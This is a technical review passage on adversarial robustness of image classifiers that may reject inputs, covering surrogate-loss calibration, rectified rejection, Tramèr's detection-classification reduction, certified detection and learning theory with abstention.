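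### When does a surrogate lead to the right decisions?

CARL and ATRO both minimize a surrogate as a way to minimize the real loss. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, examine when this works. They call a surrogate calibrated if, whatever the class probabilities at an input, bringing its expected value close enough to the minimum guarantees that the expected real loss is as close to its own minimum as desired. This meaning of "calibrated" is unrelated to whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

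Shah and colleagues analyze linear classifiers with two classes and L2 perturbations of size up to γ. The model rejects when its score is within ρ of zero. A perturbation can change the score by at most γ, so a rejection is secure if the score is within ρ − γ of zero, and an answer is secure if the score is more than ρ + γ away. They state that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for the surrogate loss to be calibrated. When both classes are equally probable, its expected value must be lowest in the secure rejection zone. When one class is even slightly more probable, it must be lowest where the model securely answers with that class.

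From this they conclude that no differentiable convex surrogate is calibrated. They also rule out surrogates whose expected value is quasi-concave in the score, meaning it never dips between two higher points. Earlier work had found that quasi-concavity was enough for calibration when there is no reject option.

The second condition conflicts with Chow's rule. If rejection has a loss of 0.2 and one class has probability 0.6, answering with that class has an expected loss of 0.4. A calibrated surrogate should therefore lead to rejection, but the condition requires an answer. The argument against convex losses relies on this condition, so it is doubtful. The quasi-concave result doesn't need the condition, because a curve with no dip cannot have its only minimum in a rejection zone in the middle.

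Shah and colleagues propose two non-convex losses, the shifted double sigmoid and shifted double ramp, but only conjecture that they are calibrated. They support the conjecture with plots and synthetic two-dimensional data. In one double-sigmoid setting, where each rejection counted as a loss of 0.2, the trained model rejected every test input. Its loss therefore stayed at 0.2 under every attack, but the model was useless because it never classified anything.

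In the related field of learning to defer, a "rejector" sends each input to the main model or to one of several experts, each with its own cost. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) shows that small perturbations can misdirect these choices. An attacker might, for instance, steer cases toward an affiliated specialist who charges per query. The paper's defense, SARD, trains the rejector with surrogate losses from the cross-entropy family. The paper shows that these surrogates are consistent, meaning that minimizing the surrogate's risk also minimizes the worst-case deferral loss. This result justifies the training objective but doesn't establish how low the deferral loss can get.

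### Rectified rejection

Pang and colleagues instead start from true confidence, which is the probability the network gives to the true class. Nobody can compute it when the model is in use. If the network labels a cat "dog" with probability 0.7 and gives "cat" 0.2, its confidence is 0.7 and its true confidence is 0.2. The two are equal when the label is right.

True confidence is a far better rejection score than ordinary confidence. On PGD-10 images at 95% TPR, the adversarially trained network's accuracy on accepted inputs was 88.75% with true confidence and 57.23% with ordinary confidence. For a normally trained network, true confidence gave 100%, but only by rejecting nearly every attacked image, since that network labels almost none of them correctly. True confidence can't be computed at test time because it requires the true label, but it can serve as a training target.

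Pang and colleagues prove that, among inputs with confidence above 1/2, true confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

1. If the label is right, true confidence equals confidence, so it is above 1/2.
2. If the label is wrong, the true class has at most the remaining probability, 1 minus the confidence, which is below 1/2.
3. Every right answer therefore has a higher true confidence than every wrong one, whatever caused the mistake.

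The method adds a small second output, or head, to the network to estimate true confidence without the label. The head takes the features from which the classifier computes its scores, passes them through two layers, and returns a number A(x) between 0 and 1. Rectified confidence is the ordinary confidence multiplied by A(x). The ideal value, A*(x), is true confidence divided by ordinary confidence, which is 1 for a right answer and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for the cat above.

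The head learns by minimizing a binary cross-entropy between rectified confidence r and true confidence t:

$$-t\log r-(1-t)\log(1-r)$$

The loss term is smallest when r = t. Training adds this term to the usual adversarial training loss and treats t as fixed, so that the term does not distort the classifier's probability for the true class. The head increases model size and training time by only about 1%. In the standard setup, the training attack targets only the classifier, although Pang and colleagues note that it could also target the head.

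### The theorem and an example

The head will be imperfect, so the theorem allows for an error ξ, which is at least 0 and below 1. The head is accurate to within ξ at an input if A(x) and A*(x) differ by at most ξ/2. An alternative version limits their ratio instead. At such inputs, if confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), rectified confidence is above 1/2 for every right answer and below 1/2 for every wrong one.

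Write p for confidence. For a right answer, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so

$$r \ge p\left(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2-\xi}\cdot\tfrac{2-\xi}{2}=\tfrac12$$

For a wrong answer, t is below 1 − 1/(2 − ξ), and t + p is at most 1, so

$$r \le t+\tfrac{p\xi}{2}= t\left(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right)+(t+p)\tfrac{\xi}{2} < \tfrac{1-\xi}{2}+\tfrac{\xi}{2}=\tfrac12$$

With ξ = 0.5, the head may be off by up to 0.25, and confidence must exceed 0.667. The table shows the least favorable value of A that this error allows.

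| Confidence | Answer | True confidence | Ideal A | Least favorable A | Rectified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | right | 0.70 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| 0.70 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.429 | 0.679 | 0.475 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.450 |
| 0.60 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.550 |

At a confidence of 0.70, a second threshold at 1/2 accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one. At 0.60, which is below the first threshold, the second threshold would do the opposite. A perfect head has ξ = 0, which puts the first threshold at 1/2. A head that always returns 1/2 has ξ = 1, which would raise the first threshold to 1 and exclude every input.

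### How much the theorem guarantees

Calculating ξ requires the true label, so ξ is unknown for a new input. Pang and colleagues reply that it doesn't need to be known. If the model uses a fixed confidence threshold γ, the theorem applies to every input above the threshold for which ξ is below 2 − 1/γ. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it covers every input above the threshold where the head is off by less than 0.375. This is valid for a population of inputs, but it can't certify any particular answer because the user can't tell which inputs are covered.

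The theorem also covers only some inputs. Pang and colleagues counted the images that met its conditions among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD-10. At the ordinary softmax temperature, 2,715 correctly labeled images met them, but only 42 of the roughly 4,600 mislabeled ones did. Many of the other mislabeled images may have had too little confidence to pass the first threshold, but it is unclear from the count how many. Lowering the temperature to 1/16 raises confidence, and the counts rise to 2,777 and 2,346. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of adversarial inputs qualify.

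More seriously, the theorem assumes that the head is accurate on the attacked input itself. If an attacker finds a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the head, the theorem no longer applies. Pang and colleagues respond that training an accurate head could be easier than training a robust classifier. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width ξ/2 and treat the head's task as choosing the right interval. For ξ = 0.1 this is a 20-class problem. A model might reach 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 70% on CIFAR-100, which has 100, so they expect 70–90% of test images to meet the theorem's condition.

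Those accuracies are for clean images. Under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, Pang and colleagues' own network labels 48.62% of CIFAR-10 images and 25.20% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. By the same reasoning, the share would be 25–49%. A larger ξ makes the head's task easier, with only four intervals at ξ = 0.5, but raises the confidence threshold. Pang and colleagues suggest certified classifiers, whose robustness is proven, as the guide to what is achievable for a head that stays accurate under every allowed perturbation.

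### Results and the authors' own attacks

For a fair comparison, Pang and colleagues mostly reject by rectified confidence alone, without the theorem's first threshold. These results therefore test the score but not the two-threshold guarantee. The table gives percent accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images at 95% TPR. The attack, PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts, is designed only to change the label. "Margin" stands for the rejection scores of CARL and ATRO.

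| Training | Rejection score | Clean | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | confidence | 86.52 | 57.30 |
| PGD adversarial training | rectified confidence | 86.91 | 58.21 |
| TRADES | confidence | 86.07 | 57.62 |
| TRADES | rectified confidence | 86.47 | 58.52 |
| CCAT | confidence | 92.44 | 51.68 |
| CCAT | rectified confidence | 94.12 | 53.89 |
| CARL | margin | 85.54 | 51.67 |
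| ATRO | margin | 73.42 | 36.04 |

Rectified rejection helps slightly with all three training methods. With PGD adversarial training the gain is 0.9 points, and each figure has a sampling error of at least half a point. On PGD-10, rectified confidence reaches 58.39%, 30 points below true confidence. In an ablation, what appears to be the same network reaches 58.49% when it rejects by its ordinary confidence, which suggests that the extra loss improves the classifier during training and the head adds nothing at test time. Training the head at a temperature of 1/8 raises the result to 61.12% but lowers clean accuracy on accepted images to 85.18%.

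Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks on the classifier and rejector together. Each maximizes a sum of two terms, with a weight that they varied:

| Term aimed at the classifier | Term aimed at the rejector |
|---|---|
| cross-entropy | logarithm of rectified confidence |
| cross-entropy | the head's training loss |
| confidence | logarithm of rectified confidence |
| confidence | the head's training loss |
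| confidence, trying several target classes | the head's training loss |

An attacker can raise an input's rectified confidence to get it accepted, and raise the head's training loss to make its estimate wrong. Each attack ran for 500 steps with 10 restarts at a budget of 8/255. Pang and colleagues report that rectified rejection still did better than the baselines. For comparison, PGD adversarial training with ordinary confidence scored between 52.19% and 56.73%, depending on the attack's objective.

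Another test measured the smallest perturbation that would succeed. Changing the label alone took an L-infinity perturbation of about 15/255, while getting past the rejector as well took about 39/255. But getting past the rejector in this test required a rectified confidence above the training set's median. That threshold would reject about half of ordinary inputs, so a 95% TPR threshold would be much easier to get past.

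*Learning to Verify* keeps an ordinary classifier fixed and trains a separate copy of it as a verifier, using attacks that fool the classifier and also lower the verifier's probability for the true label. The system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label, with thresholds that reject about 5% of clean inputs. When PGD targeted both models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 57.23% of the adversarial examples that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. The detectors it was compared with, based on confidence or internal features, did worse. Most of the improvement came from training the verifier on these attacks, which teaches it to recover the correct label of a perturbed image. The verifier is therefore an adversarially trained classifier, with the usual loss of clean accuracy. It scores 85.70% on clean images, against 92.98% for the classifier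 it checks.

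## The argument that detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proves that the link between rejecting well and labeling well holds in general, not only for *Learning to Verify*. One can turn any detector (here, a classifier with a reject option) that withstands perturbations of size ε into a classifier that never rejects and withstands perturbations of size ε/2. The new classifier needs no extra training, but running it would take an impractical amount of computation.

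A hypothetical researcher reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with a robust accuracy (100% minus robust error) of 90% at a budget of 4/255. Another reports a detector with a robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255, where rejecting a perturbed image counts as a success. By Tramèr's theorem, the detector would yield a classifier as good as the first researcher's. In 2022 most experts would have doubted that classifier, because the best one trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The detector claim deserves the same doubt, although experts had no such benchmark for it and rejecting seems the easier task.

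### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem holds for any metric, which is a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality: the direct distance from a to c never exceeds the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Suppose a detector mislabels or rejects a share α of clean inputs, and its robust error with detection is β at budget ε. Then one can construct a classifier with a clean error of at most α and a robust error of at most β at budget ε/2. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have perturbed, the classifier works as follows:

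1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, guess at random.

For the proof, take a clean input x with true label y on which the detector is robust. The detector then accepts x with label y, and for every input within ε of x it either returns y or rejects. An attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different input x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

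$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector accepts x′ and labels every accepted input within ε of x as y, so the classifier returns y. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at ε, and its robust error is at most β. Its clean error is at most α because it returns the same label as the detector whenever the detector labels a clean input.

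In the simplest example, inputs are points on a line. Let the clean inputs be 0, which belongs to class A, and 10, which belongs to class B. The detector accepts inputs less than 1 away from 0 as A and inputs less than 1 away from 10 as B, and rejects everything else. An attacker with a budget of 9 can move the A input as far as 9, where the detector still rejects it. With a budget of 9.1, the attacker can move it to 9.1, where the detector accepts it as B. The detector is therefore robust to budgets up to 9.

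The theorem then gives a classifier that is robust to perturbations of up to 4.5. If the attacker moves the A input to 4.5, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches from 0 to 9. The only accepted inputs in that range belong to A. If the attacker moves it to 4.6 and the search radius grows to 4.6, the range also includes inputs accepted as B, and the classifier may return the wrong label. A classifier that always picked the nearest accepted input would be robust to any perturbation below 5 in this example, but the theorem doesn't require the search to find the nearest one.

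The same halving appears in error-correcting codes, which protect messages against transmission errors. Suppose a sender repeats each bit five times, so that the only valid words are 00000 and 11111. A receiver can detect up to four flipped bits, since it takes five to turn one valid word into the other. To correct errors, the receiver picks the nearest valid word, which works for up to two flips. For example, it corrects 01001 to 00000. In Tramèr's construction, clean inputs correspond to valid words, and the search for an accepted input corresponds to decoding.

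### From a classifier to a detector

The reduction also works in reverse. One can build a detector from a classifier with a robust error of β at budget ε/2, and the detector's clean error and robust error with detection at ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on its input, then searches within ε/2 of that input for another input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the original input, and otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

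Suppose the classifier is robust at ε/2 on a clean input x with label y. The detector accepts x, because every input within ε/2 of x has label y. An attacker moves x to x̂, up to ε away, and the detector accepts x̂ with some label. Every input within ε/2 of x̂ must have that label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so its label is y. The accepted label is therefore y.

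The midpoint always exists under the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms, but not always under L0. If an attacker changes three values of an image, every image in between differs from the original or the altered image in at least two values, which is more than half of three. The reverse theorem therefore fails for some L0 budgets, although the paper states it for every metric.

Unlike the first construction, this one can lose clean accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels every input below 5 as A and the rest as B, and the detector searches within a distance of 4.5 from each input. The classifier correctly labels a clean A input at 2, but the detector finds B inputs from 5 to 6.5 and rejects it. In general, the detector accepts and correctly labels only the clean inputs on which the classifier is robust.

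For real networks this loss would be severe. The classifier at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard labels 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The construction would turn it into a detector for budgets up to 16/255, but the detector would correctly label only 73.71% of clean images. It would reject about a fifth of the clean images the classifier gets right, whereas CCAT's threshold may reject at most 1% of these. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) generalizes the theorem to other search radii, at which the detector rejects fewer or more clean inputs.

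### Why a slow classifier would still be a surprise

The first construction has to search for an accepted image among all images within ε/2. On CIFAR-10, with a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 color values has nine possible levels, which makes about 10^2931 candidates. Gradient methods could search faster, but with a neural network they may miss the accepted images. Tramèr considers it implausible that this approach could lead to an efficient reduction.

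The reduction preserves sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, because it uses an already trained detector and changes only how new inputs are processed. It increases only computational complexity, or running time. The question is whether unlimited running time should make robust classification much easier when the training data stay the same.

Tramèr thinks unlimited computation probably does not make robust classifiers easier to build, for three reasons. Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that, for a synthetic task with Gaussian data, robust classifiers need more data however much computation is available. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its difficulty lies in generalizing to new images. Finally, the classifier built from a detector has unlimited computation only after training, which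 should help less than having it during training.

Limits on robust classifiers that hold regardless of computation therefore also apply to detectors. On some tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a robust error of at least β at budget ε, so any detector with the same clean accuracy must have a robust error with detection of at least β at budget 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but its theorem gives 2ε.) Results showing only that robust classifiers are slow to find or run do not carry over, because the reduction itself produces a slow classifier.

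### Fourteen detectors and what they imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. He compared each detector's claimed robust accuracy at budget ε with the best known robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier at ε/2. If the detector's figure was higher, either it implied an unreported breakthrough in robust classification or it was an overestimate.

Few of the original papers gave a robust error with detection, so Tramèr often had to bound it by adding three error rates: the share of clean images the model mislabels, the share of clean images the detector rejects and the share of attacked images the detector misses. For a CIFAR-10 detector from Raghuram and colleagues (2021), these rates are 5%, 20% and 19%. They add up to 44%, so the detector's claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The claimed accuracy may be higher because the sum counts some images twice.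 Tramèr left out detectors with only a published summary score, since such scores give no useful bound.

The table shows the claims for CIFAR-10. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained the classifiers in the last column without extra data.

| Budget of the detector | Claimed robust accuracy with detection, at least | Half the budget | Best classifier's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.7 | 90% | 0.85 | 66% |
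| L2, 2.7 | 43% | 1.35 | 36% |
| L2, 2.9 | 75% | 1.45 | 30% |
| L2, 4.0 | 56% | 2.0 | 10% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 96% | 2/255 | 85% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 4/255 | 79% |
| L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% |
| L-infinity, 26/255 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% |

Miller and colleagues (2019) claimed 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. If that were true, a classifier could reach 75% at 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. Across CIFAR-10, MNIST and ImageNet, the claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known. The implied classifier exceeds the best known one by only two percentage points in one case (7% against 5%, on ImageNet) and by seven in another, but by 30 or more in several.

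Raghuram and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST against L2 perturbations of up to 8.9. This is impossible because the average L2 distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class is much smaller than 8.9. An attacker can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, and no detector can determine from the image that it used to be a 3.

Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the detector. Tramèr treated their results as worst-case estimates, which favors the detectors. Later attacks broke several of these detectors. Stutz and colleagues, for instance, tested the detector behind the claim of 81% at a perturbation budget of 20/255 and measured a robust error of 94.1% at 0.03, less than half that budget.

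### Certified detection

Certified defenses allow a cleaner comparison because their robust accuracy is proven, so no later attack can lower it. Interval bound propagation is a simple way to obtain such proofs. It replaces each input value with the range an attacker could give it, then computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2u − v, with u between 0.4 and 0.6 and v between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges in the last layer may then prove that no wrong class can score higher than the correct one.

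For a network with an "abstain" class, it is enough to prove that every wrong class always scores below either the true class or "abstain". Suppose the bounds for a cat image show that the "cat" score minus the "dog" score could fall to −0.5, but that the "abstain" score minus the "dog" score never falls below 0.3. An attacker may be able to change the network's output, but not to "dog".

A single abstain class may not cover all the adversarial images around a clean one. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore use several in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), and their network rejects an image if any abstain class scores highest. They give a simple example in which two abstain classes work far better than one. Using several abstain classes is equivalent to using one in a network with an extra layer, but the extra layer makes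 the bounds harder to prove, so they verify the network without it.

A certified classifier can also serve as a detector without an abstain class. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter compute bounds around the input as it arrives, using the predicted class in place of the unknown true one. If the bounds prove that the label is constant within ε, the original image must have had the same label. Otherwise, the system flags the input.

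This rule accepts a clean image only if the classifier is certifiably robust around it at the full budget ε, so rejection does not lower the robust error with detection. Tramèr's reverse construction searches only within ε/2, which is enough because the ε/2 regions around the clean and the perturbed image share a point. Certification can fail even where the classifier is robust, so a detector that uses certificates rejects more clean images than the theorem requires.

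Tramèr compared a certified detector from Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) with a certified classifier from Zhang and colleagues (2020), again at half the budget:

| Budget of the detector | Detector's certified accuracy | Budget of the classifier | Classifier's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The figures agree to within two points, and Tramèr takes this as evidence that current techniques handle perturbations about twice as large when they are allowed to reject inputs. But certified accuracy changes little with the budget here. At the same budget of 8/255, the detector reaches 37% and the classifier 33%, a difference of only four points. Two rows are too few to establish a factor of two, but they suggest that an abstain class adds little to certified robustness at a given budget.

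Tramèr also warns that the reduction proves less about certified defenses. Given unlimited time, anyone can certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the perturbation budget, so a slow classifier with excellent certified accuracy would not be surprising.

### Does more computation help?

The check depends on the assumption that computation alone does not make classifiers much more robust. Progress since 2022 has weakened that assumption for computation during training. In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 classifier that RobustBench lists as using no extra data had a robust accuracy of 66.10% at 8/255. The current record is 73.71%, set in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) by a large network trained on 300 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The gain of almost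 eight points came from more computation and better image generators rather than from new photographs.

MeanSparse, a modified version of their network, scored 75.28% on the standard AutoAttack tests, and *VanillaBench* still lists it as the most robust model. RobustBench has since lowered the score to 73.10%, after an attack adapted to the modification. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* took from the leaderboard for this budget all date from 2024 or earlier.

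More computation improves robustness only slowly, though. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robustness from network size, dataset size and the quality of the synthetic images. The laws predict that robustness will plateau near 90%. Their best network took just over 10^21 arithmetic operations, while matching human performance would take about 10^30, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time.

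In a small study, they also found that people label only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some perturbations make an image look like another class. This gives the check a rough ceiling, since a detector with robust accuracy well above 90% at 16/255 would imply a classifier that outperforms people at 8/255.

These results concern training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation after the input arrives. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that such computation can help in principle. Under cryptographic assumptions, it constructs a task for which no fixed model within a given training budget is secure, even against attackers much weaker than the defender. For the same task, a defender who spends roughly the square root of the training budget on computation after seeing the inputs can withstand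 attackers about as powerful as the defender.

Their task is generative, so a question can have many valid answers. They designed it for the proof, and it has little in common with labeling photographs. For classification, Gluch and colleagues instead prove that every learnable task has either a secure defense or a single attack that fools every defender whose resources are at most about the square root of the attacker's. The assumption behind Tramèr's check therefore does not hold in general. It remains plausible for image classifiers, since nobody has shown that a long search at test time can raise a classifier's accuracy from 30% to 75%.

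### How much is a factor of two worth?

Tramèr concludes that the option to reject does not help robustness, "or at least, not much". Whether this holds depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. At an L2 budget of 2, the best classifier in the survey labels 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The reverse theorem implies that a detector at that budget could match a classifier's accuracy at a budget of 1, which is between 36% and 66% in the survey. Rejection could therefore raise robust accuracy by 26 to 56 percentage points.

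The potential gain is smaller under the L-infinity norm. Rebuffi and colleagues' best classifier without extra data has 64.58% accuracy under attack at 8/255 on RobustBench, and the survey lists 79% at 4/255, so a detector might gain about 14 points. Even if a detector can only handle perturbations twice as large as a classifier can, it may be much more accurate at the same perturbation size. However, the theorem's construction uses a slow search, and the resulting detector might label no more clean images correctly than attacked ones.

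Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tested a fast approximation that uses PGD instead of exhaustive search to look for a differently labeled image within 2/255 of the input, and rejects the input if it finds one. With an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44.8% without rejection to 63.4% with it. This gain is uncertain because a separate comparison of attacks in the paper gives 45.8% for what appears to be the same detector under the same kind of attack, which would mean rejection adds almost nothing.

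Palumbo and colleagues also extend the reduction to defenders who can train on the unlabeled test inputs, including those an attacker has perturbed. They prove that, for classes a given distance apart, adding rejection lets such a defender tolerate perturbations three times as large. The proof may not apply in practice, because the learning procedure may find no suitable detector. Their practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10, which they note passes Tramèr's check because it is below the 79% that classifiers reach at half the perturbation budget.

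Much of the improvement from 63.4% to 73.9% may have come from the attacker's lack of access to the final network. The defender trains that network after receiving the attacked images, so the attacker has to develop the attack on substitute networks. When Palumbo and colleagues removed the part of the training loss that uses the test images, accuracy fell only to 72.5%.

### Perturbations without a metric

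The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which some realistic attacks don't satisfy. An adversarial patch replaces a small region of an image, like a sticker on a road sign, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of adjacent pixels it covers. Suppose an attacker puts a 5-by-5 patch in the top left corner. The classifier built in the proof would search for an image the detector accepts by changing some 5-by-5 region, which might be in the bottom right corner. The result would differ from the original image in two distant places, which no small patch could cover. A detector that is robust to patches may mislabel such an image, so the classifier isn't guaranteed to be robust. Whether rejecting patched images is much easier than classifying them correctly remains open.

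The reduction is stronger for attacks such as adversarial frames, which can change the border of an image in any way but leave the interior intact. Changing the border twice still changes only the border, so the attacker could have made every image found in the search directly. The proof therefore gives a classifier that is robust to the same frames as the detector, and rejection offers no advantage beyond speed.

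### Applying the check to CCAT

Stutz and colleagues report enough results to check CCAT, which was not among the 14 detectors. On CIFAR-10, its robust error is 68.4% at the L-infinity budget of 0.03 used in training, and 52.2% at an L2 budget of 2, which training did not include.

| Budget of CCAT | CCAT's robust accuracy | Half the budget | Robust accuracy of classifiers in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
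| L-infinity, 0.03 | 31.6% | 0.015 (just under 4/255) | 79% at 4/255 |
| L2, 2 | 47.8% | 1 | 66% at 0.85, 36% at 1.35 |

Neither figure implies an unusually robust classifier. The L-infinity result is far below what classifiers achieve at half the budget. For L2, linear interpolation between the two survey figures gives about 57% at a budget of 1, which is also above CCAT's 47.8%.

The L2 claim looks bolder compared with classifiers that also had not trained on L2 attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) reports results for a small ResNet-18 at the same budget, L2 1. The network's robust accuracy was 40.7% after training on L2 attacks of size 0.5 and 24.4% after training on L-infinity attacks. CCAT's result would imply a classifier about twice as robust as the one trained on L-infinity attacks.

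CCAT's figures also use Stutz and colleagues' measure, which penalizes rejected clean images less than Tramèr's does. CCAT's clean errors with and without the threshold imply that it accepts about 95% of clean images. Under Tramèr's measure, its robust accuracy with detection would therefore be between about 27% and 35% for the L-infinity attack, and between 43% and 50% for L2. Both ranges still pass the check.

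On MNIST, CCAT's claim is much stronger. Its robust error at an L2 budget of 3 is 0.3%, which implies that a classifier exists with roughly 99.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.5. The closest figure in Tramèr's survey is 72% at 2.1. That classifier would do at least as well at 1.5, but 99.7% would still be remarkable, so this result deserves more suspicion than those on CIFAR-10.

A claim can pass the check and still be false, as CCAT's L2 result on CIFAR-10 shows. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by the L-infinity limit of 0.03 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.66. Every perturbation within the L-infinity budget is therefore also within the L2 budget of 2. An L2 attacker can use all the successful L-infinity attacks, so the robust error for L2 should be about 68% or more. Even allowing for the way Stutz and colleagues leave out images, it must be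 at least 65%.

They measured 52.2%, so their L2 attacks must have missed many adversarial examples that their L-infinity attacks found. The same contradiction appears on SVHN, where the robust error is 39.1% for L-infinity and 29.0% for L2 at the same two budgets. The check could not have revealed this, because some defense could possibly reach a robust accuracy of 47.8% at this budget, even though CCAT does not.

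## What learning theory guarantees when a learner may abstain

Tramèr's reduction limits how much rejection can help against small perturbations of a single input. Learning theorists have also studied attackers who may submit any input. In several of these settings, they proved that a learner can succeed if it may abstain but not if it must always answer. The proofs rely on information that a deployed image classifier often lacks, such as a batch of test inputs to inspect before answering.

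### An example with two regions

Suppose the true rule is known to be either "always 0" or "0 in region A and 1 in region B". All training inputs come from A and have label 0, so they fit both rules. An attacker then submits test inputs only from B. If the two rules are equally likely, a learner that must answer mislabels half of the test inputs on average, however much training data it has. A learner that may abstain can avoid all mistakes by rejecting every input from B, and it can still answer every input from A.

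*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) limits how many normal inputs the learner rejects, where "normal" means drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It doesn't limit the share of all test inputs rejected, because the learner can reject the entire test set. The test set starts as n normal inputs, and the attacker may replace any of them with anything. The attacker knows the training data, the trained classifier and the algorithm. The learner sees the resulting test inputs, without labels, before deciding which to reject.

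The guarantee assumes that there are two classes and that the true rule belongs to a known set of functions with VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can give every combination of labels. Thresholds on a line, which label everything to the right of some point 1 and the rest 0, have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single input either label, but with two inputs they cannot label the left one 1 and the right one 0. Intervals, which label everything between two points 1 and the rest 0, have a VC dimension of 2.

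With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and mislabels, and the share of the original normal inputs that it rejects, are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For intervals with δ = 1%, the limit is 7.6% with 10,000 training and 10,000 test inputs, and 0.9% with a million of each.

### How the algorithm chooses what to reject

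The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that labels every training input correctly.
2. Among the functions that agree with h on all training inputs, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε* of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to label everything not rejected.

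In the two-region example, h might be "always 0". The other rule agrees with h throughout A but disagrees on every test input, so Rejectron rejects B.

The true rule always agrees with h on the training inputs, so it is a candidate in step 2. If h mislabeled more than a share ε* of the test inputs still accepted, the true rule would disagree with h on every mislabeled one, and the algorithm could not stop. Rejectron also never rejects a training input. Because it needs at most 1/ε* rounds, its rejection rule is simple enough that it rarely rejects new normal inputs either.

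Step 2 requires only an ordinary learning algorithm that minimizes errors. The algorithm runs on a data set that contains each training input n + 1 times with h's label, and each accepted test input once with the opposite label.

Learning an interval on a line illustrates why the learner must see the test inputs. Suppose the true rule labels one interval 1 and everything else 0, and all training inputs have label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between neighboring training inputs, but rejecting every gap would reject almost every new normal input. A learner that sees the test inputs can instead reject those in gaps that contain more than k of them, and answer 0 for the rest. It makes at most k mistakes, because the interval lies within a single gap.

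A confidence threshold fixed in advance has no such protection, since an attacker who finds one accepted mistake can submit it repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this by taking one misclassified image of each of eight handwritten letters and making 3,000 near-copies of each, changing a single pixel by at most 4 brightness steps out of 256. These copies defeated SelectiveNet, a network with a trained reject option. A simplified version of the new method, which trains a model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, kept both errors and rejections of normal letters low. This was a mild test, though, because thousands of near-identical images are easy to spot.

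The guarantee needs far more data than ordinary learning. When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the error shrinks roughly as d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that here, for some classes, no learner can do better than about √(d/n). For those classes, getting down to 1% takes about 100 times as much data. If even the best function in the class mislabels a share η of both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

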